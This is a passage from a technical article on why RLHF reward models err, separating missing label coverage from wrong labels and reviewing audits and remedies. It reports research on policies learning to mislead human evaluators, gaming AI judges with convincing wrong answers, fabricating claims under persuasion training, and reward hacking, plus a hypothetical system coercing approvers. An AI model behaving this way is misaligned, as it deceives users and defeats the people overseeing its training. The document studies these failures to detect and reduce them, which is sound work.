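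A later check casts doubt on how the models came to behave this way. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward models for QuALITY never received the passage. The policy received so little of it that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward could therefore hardly track correctness, and the policy had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the setup based on chat preferences with a newer language model and gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

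Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The original evaluators had the passage, so their judgments remain evidence that people found the later wrong answers more convincing. The doubt is whether ordinary RLHF would produce such answers when the reward model can check them. The QuALITY result involves both persuasive errors and a reward model with a partial view. The programming setup had a smaller problem of the same kind because the training code cut off about a third of the prompts.

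The same pattern appears in later experiments with AI judges that can see the whole problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer grade-school math problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution, and train on the results. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 55 percent of the wrong answers after training, up from 44 percent before. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller, about 9 points, in a test where the model could reason normally and answered most questions correctly.

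In this experiment the judge labels the policy's own outputs, so the growing gap comes from wrong labels, not from missing coverage. As a control, Zhou instead rewarded exact agreement with the known solution. The judge's acceptance rate no longer rose, and accuracy improved by about 3 points. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar control with two small models. True labels raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.4 points, while a judge's reward left it flat. The smaller model showed no clear gain from either. The judge accepted one answer that worked fluently through a word problem but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

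In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned reward for changing another party's beliefs. On a set of criminal cases with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This is an extreme case, since ordinary labelers are supposed to reward correctness, but it shows what a policy may learn if labelers reward only how convinced they are.

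Convincing wrong answers usually involve both kinds of error. Extending the dataset to cover them adds wrong labels, because labelers mistakenly approve them. Correcting the labels in the original dataset may not be enough either, because it contains few such answers. The controls with true rewards combined the two changes, since they scored the policy's new outputs correctly throughout training. Wen and colleagues also ran such a control, and found that accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

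### A bias carried over to new inputs

Suppose the assistant's labelers give short answers an undeserved 1-point bonus for a confident tone. The reward model learns the bonus and also applies it to the unlabeled twenty-page reports. Correcting those labels would remove the bonus from the short answers and, if the reward model had no other source for it, from the reports too.

Extending the labels to reports would replace the carried-over bonus with whatever bonus labelers give reports for their tone. If labelers check a report's sources and ignore its tone, the bonus falls to 0. If tone sways them as much as before, it stays at 1. If they rely on tone more in long reports, it may rise to 2, which would double the error.

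Wrong labels are a cause of the error in all three versions. If the labelers would judge reports properly, missing coverage is also a cause, because either correcting the labels or adding the missing coverage would remove the error. The split into two gaps can't show both causes in this case. The label-implied reward for a report is correct, so the split assigns the whole error to the gap between the learned and the label-implied reward. That is accurate for the report, but it doesn't show that the error started with wrong labels on short answers.

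There is little direct evidence for this case. In the closest experiment, Tien and colleagues simulated labelers who sometimes made mistakes, especially when two runs were close in value. In the feeding task, they measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. On runs like those in the labeled data, the reward learned from imperfect labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 versus 0.165). On runs produced during policy training, it was farther away (0.164 versus 0.130). Label errors can therefore do harm outside the labeled data that wouldn't show up in a test on runs like the labeled ones. But the simulated mistakes were random, so the experiment doesn't show that a consistent bias carries over to runs outside the labeled data.

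### How much the verdicts depend on our choices

Whether an input counts as covered depends on how finely we describe it, so a detailed enough description makes every new input uncovered and a coarse enough one makes every input covered. The feeding runs seem covered if we describe them only by the distance between spoon and mouth, but uncovered if we add which side of the mouth the spoon is on. The relevant features are those that affect the true reward or the labelers' choices. The side is relevant because moving the spoon farther back stops being good once it passes the mouth. Developers can choose the wrong features, but new labels can reveal the mistake.

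The phrase "the same labelers" can be just as ambiguous. *Pop quiz*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical AI system that writes software changes. During training, programmers correctly judge which changes are useful. After deployment, the system confines people and forces them to approve changes that do nothing. If extending the labels to these changes means asking programmers who are free to refuse, they would reject the changes, so the error came from missing coverage. If it means asking the captives, they would approve the changes, and the new labels would be wrong.

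The standard used affects whether the labels count as wrong, and therefore whether either change would leave an error. The gap between the learned reward and the reward the labels imply doesn't depend on the standard, so designers with different standards can still agree on its size.

*Pop quiz* concludes that many failures don't fit cleanly into one category and advises against trying to sort them all. A commenter on it adds that rewards people would have given in situations outside the training data had no effect on the trained system, so they can't explain its failures. Both points are reasons not to name a single cause for everything a deployed system does wrong. They are weaker objections to the test used here, which predicts what would happen if developers collected particular labels and retrained the system. That prediction can be right or wrong once developers have specified the features,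 what the labelers see, the conditions they work under and the standard. Different specifications can lead to different verdicts because they describe different changes to the data.

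## How to find out which error is present

Developers can't collect unlimited labels or relabel a whole dataset by the true reward, so they have to diagnose errors from samples. The cheapest checks use only ordinary labels or none, and some of these checks can reveal missing coverage. To find wrong labels, developers have to check ordinary labels against expert labels, which are scarcer but more reliable.

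### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers usually set aside part of the labeled data and measure how often the reward model prefers the response that the labeler chose. The same labelers supplied these test labels, so the test counts their mistakes as correct. In our earlier example, 60 percent of labelers chose a wrong, confident answer over a correct, hedged one. On such pairs, a reward model that prefers the wrong answer scores 60 percent, while one that prefers the correct answer scores only 40 percent.

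Liu and colleagues point out that held-out comparisons also lack whatever the training data lack, which may include the outputs that optimization leads to. Reward models with similar accuracy on these comparisons can still disagree about which output is best. In an early experiment in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences to get 25 reward models. At the largest size, accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

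Better test labels solve only the first problem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on mostly unpublished prompts, with answers checked by programs, AI judges and manual review. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 selection, but they were much less informative about reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 50 to 68 percent produced about equally good systems, but results dropped sharply when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or was trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

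Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker relationship. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The stand-in also supplied the test labels, so mistaken labelers can't explain the result. The correlation is low partly because accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. If a reward model ranks the worse of two answers first but still scores it below the policy's average, training will usually make that answer less likely. Shang and colleagues devised a measure that ignores such harmless mistakes, and it usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4.

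### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Novelty detectors measure how much an input differs from a set of familiar ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures the Mahalanobis distance between the reward model's internal representation of each policy output and its representations of the starting model's outputs. This distance accounts for how widely the starting model's outputs vary in each direction. The method flags policy outputs that lie improbably far from them and uses the flagged share to measure reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without a correspondingly high true reward.

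*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses prediction error instead. One network is trained to predict the outputs of a second, fixed network on typical responses from the starting model. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, so a large error indicates that a response is unusual. Training this detector requires prompts but no new preference labels.

Both methods compare inputs with other inputs without checking any label against a more accurate one. The assistant's short answers are familiar, so a novelty detector would not flag them even if most of their labels were wrong. Both methods also define "familiar" by the starting model's outputs. If the labeled responses came from another model, an output could count as familiar and still be missing from the labeled data.

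Detection can also be unreliable. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on English summaries and then on French, Spanish and German translations. Its accuracy fell from 72.3 to 70.3 percent when they translated only the prompts, and to 65.7 percent when they translated only the summaries. Their detector used nothing but the two rewards in a pair:

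novelty = −ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A translated pair received a higher novelty score than an English one 63 to 77 percent of the time, depending on which parts they had translated, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The formula is also weak when a policy is optimizing the reward, because high rewards lower a pair's novelty score. Two responses that each score 0 have a novelty of −0.69, while two that each score 5 have a novelty of −5.69. The outputs that the reward model overrates most will therefore tend to get the lowest novelty scores.

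Slightly unfamiliar responses may be more dangerous than very strange ones. When LeVine and colleagues randomly changed a few words in each response, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. When they changed many words, its confidence fell too.

Different signs of unfamiliarity can contradict each other. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares policies trained with increasingly strong penalties for departing from the starting model. As the penalty grew, the policies' responses moved steadily closer to the center of the reward model's training data, which suggests better coverage. But uncertainty across a group of reward models also rose steadily, which points to worse coverage. The paper attributes this to the more conservative policies producing a narrower range of responses, in a region where the reward models' scores happened to differ. Distance from the center is also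 a crude measure, since a response can be close to the average of the labeled data without resembling any labeled example.

### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models trained on the same labels can differ widely where labels are missing, so disagreement among them is a sign of missing coverage or too few labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning moved a policy away from its starting point, reward models ranked its outputs less and less alike, especially if the models had different pretraining seeds.

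Combining several reward models into an ensemble removes some of their individual errors. In one of the summary experiments, the summary chosen by best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the starting model's summary 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds raised this to 90 percent. Developers can also penalize outputs on which the models disagree, which we discuss under remedies for missing coverage.

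Agreement among reward models, however, doesn't show that they are right. In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summary task, the policy's outputs doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes.

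Their explanation is that all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from the labeled data. The lists fit this explanation because preferred and rejected responses contained them equally often. That isn't conclusive, because labelers may still have favored lists among otherwise similar responses. Reward models can agree with each other when either kind of error is present, or when there is no error.

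Adding more reward models doesn't remove an error they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy trained on the average of n independently trained reward models. As n grows, the policy's performance approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the same procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves it. If the procedure produces biased rewards on average, the policy's performance approaches that of a policy trained on the biased average.

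AI judges from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The errors of two judges correlated at 0.391 on average. A standard formula converts k judges with an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

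k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on preference pairs with known answers. Each model was 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

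### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can identify an error that all the judges share, unless it adds outside evidence or further assumptions. The proof takes one line. Each judge's score is the response's quality plus that judge's error, so for any function h of the response,

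score = quality + error = (quality + h) + (error − h)

If we add h to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab require h to average zero over the possible responses to a prompt, so it can change which response is better but not the average quality. Suppose three judges score two answers that the system is equally likely to give:

| | Confident answer | Hedged answer |
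|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three judges | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| First possibility: true quality | 8 | 6 |
| First possibility: errors | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Second possibility: true quality | 5 | 9 |
| Second possibility: errors | +2, +3, +4 | −4, −3, −2 |

In the first case, the judges rank the answers correctly. In the second, they all overrate the confident answer (h = −3) and underrate the hedged one (h = +3). The judges disagree with each other by the same amounts in both cases, so neither more judges nor a better statistical method would distinguish them.

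Developers therefore need an outside standard, but Afrin and Shihab warn that noise in the standard looks like an error shared by all the judges. If an expert accidentally rates a response one point too low, every judge appears to have overrated it by one point. Suppose ten judges make independent errors with a variance of 1, and the expert ratings contain noise with a variance of 0.5. The judges' measured errors then correlate at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and the formula above gives an effective number of only 2.5 independent judges instead of ten.

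Noise in the reference labels probably doesn't explain much of the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found. When they deliberately reversed between 1 and 10 percent of the labels for ten smaller models, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

Afrin and Shihab solve this by measuring each judge's errors against two separate standards. The covariance between the two sets of measurements excludes the noise in each standard, provided that noise is unrelated to the other standard's noise and to the judges' errors. This condition is most plausible when the standards work differently, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. Two AI judges from different families were poor substitutes. Their ratings correlated at 0.42 on math problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a bad standard for the open-ended prompts.

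### An audit with four cells

To tell missing coverage from wrong labels, developers can collect ordinary and expert labels on both covered and new inputs. Each of the four cells answers a different question:

| | Ordinary labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Covered inputs, held out from the labeled data | Has the reward model learned the labelers' choices? | Were those choices right? |
| New inputs, produced by the optimized policy | Does what it learned carry over? | Would ordinary labels be right here too? |

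The ordinary labels on new inputs have to come from the same labelers, with the same instructions and information as before. Several of them should judge each pair, so that taking the majority verdict removes most random mistakes. The experts apply the standard the designers intend.

Suppose an audit of our assistant compares pairs of short answers with pairs of twenty-page reports and finds these rates of disagreement:

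| Comparison | Short answers | Long reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and ordinary labels | 22% | 46% |
| Ordinary labels and expert labels | 15% | 17% |
| Reward model and expert labels | 33% | 51% |

The first row shows missing coverage. The reward model predicts the labelers' verdicts fairly well on short answers but little better than chance on reports. Some of the extra disagreement on reports could arise because labelers are nearly split on many of them, which makes the majority verdict hard for any model to predict. The developers can check this by asking a second panel from the same pool to judge the same reports. If its verdicts differ from the first panel's on only 10 percent of reports, inconsistency among labelers can't explain most of the reward model's 46 percent disagreement with them.

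The second row shows label error. Ordinary labels are wrong on 15 percent of short answers and only slightly more often on reports, so the developers could improve the reward model by collecting ordinary labels on reports. If the labelers had differed from the experts on 40 percent of reports, ordinary labels would have been of little use.

The third row isn't the sum of the first two, because two errors can cancel. Where ordinary and expert labels differ on short answers, the reward model matches the ordinary labels on 13 percent of all pairs and the expert labels on 2 percent. Judging it by expert labels instead of ordinary ones raises its error rate by 13 − 2 = 11 points, from 22 to 33 percent. A developer who compared only those two error rates would underestimate how often the ordinary labels are wrong.

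With 400 pairs of each kind, these percentages have margins of error between 3.5 and 5 points. The experts need to judge only 800 pairs, which is few compared with a typical preference dataset. Adding pairs reduces the margin much more than asking more judges about the same pairs. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs, each with votes from ten AI judges, and tested whether the judges favored one set of responses over another. The result was statistically significant in 79 percent of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52 percent when they treated each pair as one observation.

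Experts make mistakes too, and each mistake can make a correct ordinary label look wrong. If ordinary labels are wrong on 11 percent of short answers and experts are wrong at random on 5 percent, the audit will find about 15 percent disagreement. Having two experts judge some of the pairs separately helps to correct for this. If each expert is wrong on 5 percent of pairs, independently of the other, they will disagree with each other on 9.5 percent. But if the experts share a bias, their agreement won't reveal it, for the same reason that the judges' scores couldn't.

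It takes far more data to guarantee that a policy won't exploit a remaining error than to diagnose an error. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee for best-of-N selection and tested it on math problems with 80 pairs of responses. The guarantee was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

### Splitting the increase in error

Our example sorts inputs into short answers and long reports, but a real policy's outputs may differ from the labeled data in many ways at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for such cases called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), which splits the difference between a model's errors on two datasets into three parts. The method is designed for prediction models in general. To apply it here, we take held-out labeled data with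 ordinary labels as the first dataset and the policy's outputs with expert labels as the second.

The first step is to find inputs that are common in both datasets, because only there can we compare the two kinds of label fairly. If p(x) is how often an input occurs in the labeled data and q(x) is how often it occurs among the policy's outputs, the method defines a shared distribution

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

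This is large where both frequencies are large, and zero where either is zero. Suppose labelers have by now judged some one-page summaries as well as short answers:

| Kind of input | Labeled data | Policy outputs | Shared distribution | Error, ordinary labels | Error, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 70% | 20% | 51% | 22% | 33% |
| One-page summaries | 30% | 30% | 49% | 32% | 43% |
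| Long reports | 0% | 50% | 0% | n/a | 51% |

The developers don't know these frequencies, so the second step is to train a classifier to guess which dataset an input came from. With equal numbers of inputs from both datasets, an ideal classifier gives the probability q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) that an input is a policy output. That probability is 22 percent (0.2/0.9) for short answers, 50 percent for summaries, and 100 percent for reports.

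The developers use these probabilities to weight the data they already have. They weight each labeled input by the probability that it is a policy output, and each policy output by the probability that it is a labeled input. Short answers make up 70 percent of the labeled data and get a weight of 0.22, while summaries make up 30 percent and get a weight of 0.5. The products of share and weight are nearly equal, so the shared distribution is about half short answers and half summaries. Reports get a weight of zero.

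The third step is to calculate four error rates and subtract each from the next:

| Inputs | Labels | Reward model's error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled data | Ordinary | 25% | |
| Shared distribution | Ordinary | 27% | 2 points |
| Shared distribution | Expert | 38% | 11 points |
| Policy outputs | Expert | 45% | 7 points |

The first increase happens because the policy produces a larger share of summaries, which were already harder for the reward model than short answers. The second comes from wrong labels, since the inputs stay the same and only the labels change. The third comes from inputs that are more common among the policy's outputs than in the shared distribution, mainly the reports. Together they account for the full 20-point increase from 25 to 45 percent. They don't explain the original 25 percent, which may include random label noise or patterns that the reward model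 failed to learn.

DISDE needs labels in only two of the audit's four cells, because reweighting provides the two middle rows. Developers already have the ordinary labels on the old data, so they only have to buy expert labels on the policy's outputs.

Cai and colleagues tested whether each part of the increase points to the right remedy, using models that predict employment from census data. In one test, they trained a model on West Virginia without education data and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed much of the increase to a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61 to 70 percent.

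In another test, the researchers trained a model only on data from people aged 25 or under. DISDE attributed most of the drop in performance to unfamiliar inputs, and adding new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. When the training data merely overrepresented young people, DISDE attributed more of the drop to familiar but harder inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had created the problems themselves, and they didn't test the method on reward models.

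### Dividing a labeling budget

In our example, additional ordinary labels on short answers and summaries would be the worst labels to buy, because they would reinforce the mistakes behind the 11-point increase and do little about the other two. The 2-point increase requires no new labels, since the developers can give the existing summaries more weight. The remaining options are expert labels on familiar inputs and new labels on reports.

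The size of each increase only roughly predicts how much a remedy would help. Suppose expert labels on short answers and summaries lower the reward model's error on them by 11 points. These inputs make up half of the policy's outputs, so the overall error falls by 5.5 points. It falls by 11 points only if the reward model improves equally on reports, which might happen if it had applied the labelers' bias to them too. Labels on reports might lower the error there from 51 to 38 percent, the level on the shared inputs, which would reduce the overall error by 6.5 points. Either purchase could therefore be the better one.

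The choice may depend on the cost of labels. The audit found that ordinary labelers judge reports almost as well as short answers, so the developers can use them for the reports. If an expert label costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, 3,000 ordinary labels on reports cost the same as 300 expert labels on familiar inputs. The developers could buy one batch of each, train a separate reward model with each batch, and test both models on new policy outputs that experts have labeled. They would then spend most of the remaining budget on whichever kind of label lowered the error more. With 1,000 test pairs, each error rate has a margin of about 3 percentage points, so this pilot would detect only fairly large gains.

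### Where the decomposition fails

If the policy produces almost nothing that resembles the labeled data, there are too few shared inputs to compare. Suppose 1 percent of the assistant's outputs are short answers like those in the labeled data, and the rest are reports. If experts label 1,000 outputs, only about ten will be short answers, and the error measured on those ten will have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The developers would do better to have experts judge some of the old labeled data directly, as in the four-cell audit.

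The result also depends on which features the classifier receives. If it receives only the topic, and reports cover the same topics as short answers, it can't tell the two datasets apart. Every input then counts as shared, and the method attributes the entire 20-point increase to wrong labels. If it receives the full text, it may separate the datasets perfectly by an irrelevant difference, such as a new opening phrase in the policy's outputs, and then no inputs count as shared.

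Cai and colleagues found a real case of the first problem in a model that classifies land use from satellite images. A training method had made the model's features similar for older and newer images. This reduced the loss that DISDE attributed to unfamiliar inputs but increased the loss it attributed to a changed relationship between features and outcomes. The model did no better overall on the newer images.

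Random noise in the ordinary labels can hide label error. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so developers can't take a majority vote. If one label in ten is a random slip, an error of 27 percent against those labels corresponds to about 21 percent against labels without such slips. The increase due to systematic label error would then be 17 points instead of 11.

Averages can also hide where the labels are wrong. An 11-point increase might combine no error on questions about dates with a very large error on medical questions, where expert labels would be most useful. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such groups. It tests whether any group above a chosen size has lost more accuracy than a chosen limit, separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes. This yes-or-no test takes less data than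 estimating the loss for every group.

The last increase is the hardest to interpret, because the inputs may be both unfamiliar and difficult to judge. A twenty-page report may be harder to judge than a short answer, even for a reward model trained on plenty of labeled reports. Some of the 7 points may also come from a bias that the reward model learned on short answers and carried over to reports. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and last increases is partly arbitrary, and recommend treating them as similar when diagnosing a model.

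The pilot with labeled reports helps separate these causes. If the reward model's error against ordinary labels on new reports falls from 46 percent to near its 22 percent error on short answers, missing coverage caused most of the error. If the error barely falls after several thousand labels, the reports may be too hard for this reward model to judge, or it may need many more labels. The developers should run these tests on outputs from the current policy, because auditing other inputs can't show that a bias is gone, as we explain under remedies for wrong labels.

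## Remedies for missing coverage

The most direct remedy for missing coverage is to collect labels on the inputs that lack them. When that is too slow or expensive, developers can give more weight to their most relevant existing labels, or keep the policy away from outputs that the reward model can't score reliably. None of these remedies involves checking whether the labels are right, so we also have to ask what each one does when they are wrong.

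### New labels on the policy's own outputs

Optimization moves the policy away from the outputs that people labeled, but developers can collect new labels as it changes. In this process, called iterated RLHF, they sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model, optimize the policy again, and repeat.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated it on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of 52,000 instructions for chatbots. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the "gold model", chose the better answer in each pair in place of human labelers. The researchers trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on these choices and optimized the policy against it. They then used the gold model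 to score the policy's answers.

After a single round, the policy did well at first, but its average gold score fell below zero as optimization continued past a KL divergence of about 200 from the starting model. To see how later rounds could prevent this, Wolf and colleagues compared three training sets for the reward model: only the newest labels, the same number of labels drawn equally from all rounds, and all labels pooled.

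All three prevented the collapse, and pooling gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pooled set had 4,000 labeled pairs and the others had 1,000, so pooling may have done best because it used more labels. The result with only the newest labels is cleaner evidence about coverage, because that reward model had no more labels than the first one, but its labeled pairs came from a policy that had already been optimized.

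Pooling requires training on a growing dataset every round. Keeping the reward models from all rounds and using their average or lowest score takes less compute. With 70 million parameters per model, this did not match pooling, but with 160 million it came close by the fourth round.

The gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of learned and gold scores during each round of optimization. They first moved closer together, as the policy approached the kind of outputs in the labeled data, then apart as it went beyond them. New labels cover the last policy's outputs, but the next round of optimization leads to different ones.

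This process may never settle. A theorem about repeated retraining guarantees that it will settle if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model leads to only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition.

A better reward model doesn't necessarily undo what a policy learned from a worse one. Restarting each round of optimization from the original model was the most reliable choice. When optimization instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

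The labels in this study contain no systematic error because the gold model defines the truth. This isolates the effect of coverage but leaves open how human labelers would change the result. Optimized outputs may be harder for people to judge than ordinary ones. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, for example, accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before it. If so, every round would add wrong labels on the outputs that the policy favors. The learned reward would still approach the reward implied by the labels, which in the simulation was the gold score, but the true reward would stagnate or fall.

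The simulation couldn't reveal such a failure, because any answer that the gold model overrates counts as good. The gold model is also a reward model with limited coverage, so some of the measured improvement may come from answers that exploit its errors.

### Pairs designed to separate features

Labels on the policy's outputs cover only the combinations of features that the policy produces. If its confident answers are also its longest, more pairs of the same kind won't show whether labelers care about confidence or length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that developers control the features of the responses they show to labelers instead of collecting preferences passively. One of their examples is completeness and conciseness, which labelers rarely see together because complete answers are usually long. Developers could have a language model write answers with both features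 and include them in the comparisons.

Deliberately writing pairs that separate two correlated qualities can save many labels. In the UltraFeedback experiment, when truthfulness and instruction-following correlated at 0.9, only about 14 percent of pairs separated them. Developers would need to collect about 35,000 ordinary pairs to get 5,000 that do, but they could write 5,000 such pairs directly. With the number of labels held constant, removing the correlation raised accuracy on opposed pairs by 6.7 points, which suggests how much this remedy helps.

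Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also adapt the average marginal component effect, which measures what a single feature contributes. It is the probability that a response with the feature beats one without it when the two are alike in every other way, averaged over those other features. Estimating it for ten features to within five percentage points takes about 3,850 comparisons, or 385 for each, far fewer than the million ordered pairs that ten yes-or-no features allow. But because it is an average, it can hide the fact that people like brevity in summaries and dislike it in stories.

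For the assistant's reports, developers could take a correct report and prepare three variants: one with a factual error, one with a more confident tone, and one with both. Comparisons among the four would show whether labelers notice the error in a twenty-page report and how much the tone sways them.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) automates the approach. A language model rewrites an answer so that it differs mainly in one attribute that ought to matter, and the method labels the better version as the winner. Rewriting can accidentally change other features, so the method also creates pairs labeled as ties. For instance, it takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question, where neither deserves a reward. If the reward model has learned to favor bullet points, training on these ties teaches it not to reward them when the content is irrelevant.

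No labeler judges these generated pairs. Their labels depend on a list of attributes that ought to matter, so besides improving coverage, the method can counteract a labeler's bias if the list is right or introduce a new error if it is wrong.

If ordinary labelers judge the designed pairs, their bias stays in the labels. The pairs make that bias easier to measure, because a labeler who prefers one of two equally correct answers must be responding to something else, such as tone. But unless developers act on that measurement, a reward model trained on the pairs will also learn the bias more precisely.

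### Reweighting old labels

Developers may already have some relevant labels that have little influence because they are a small part of the dataset. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old labels but give each pair of responses the weight

π(y | x) π(y′ | x) / [π_ref(y | x) π_ref(y′ | x)]

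where π is the current policy and π_ref is the model that produced the labeled responses. A pair that the current policy would produce ten times as often counts ten times as much. The developers then continue optimizing the policy against the retrained reward model, and can repeat both steps.

The weights matter most when the reward model is too simple to fit all the labels. Suppose labelers want short summaries to be longer and long summaries to be shorter. In 90 percent of the labeled pairs both summaries are short, and labelers choose the longer one 73 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent both are long, and labelers choose the longer one 27 percent of the time. Labelers therefore choose the longer summary in 68.5 percent of all pairs, so a reward model that can learn only a single bonus for extra length sets it to ln(0.685/0.315), or +0.78.

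Optimizing against this bonus makes the summaries longer. Once 90 percent of the pairs the policy produces contain two long summaries, the method gives each long pair a weight of 9 and each short pair a weight of 1/9. Without any new labels, the bonus then becomes −0.78, and the policy learns to stop adding length. A more flexible reward model could have learned both preferences from the original data, which would have made the weights less necessary.

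Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. The table shows how often that model scored the trained policy's response higher than a reference response.

| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | One reweighting | Two reweightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
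| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three training runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, both labeled the data and judged the results. In the only comparison of training times, the method took 19 percent longer than standard RLHF.

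These gains are large, but the weights may explain little of them. A text's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can be extremely large or small. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights, using a formula that keeps each one below about 10 and then raising the result to the power 0.001. No pair could then have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that the current policy was 10^100 times less likely to produce still had a weight of 0.79.

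The method also measures the drift penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard RLHF won 59.6 percent of comparisons and the full method won 71.7 percent. Changing only the penalty's reference point raised the win rate to 67.5 percent. The other 4.2 points came with the retrained reward model, but the comparison didn't include one retrained with equal weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed.

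Reweighting can't replace missing labels. If no labeled pair contains a long summary, there are no such pairs to give more weight to. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the weights are always defined, because a language model gives every possible text a positive probability. But as with positivity for exact texts, this is of little use when the dataset contains no relevant examples.

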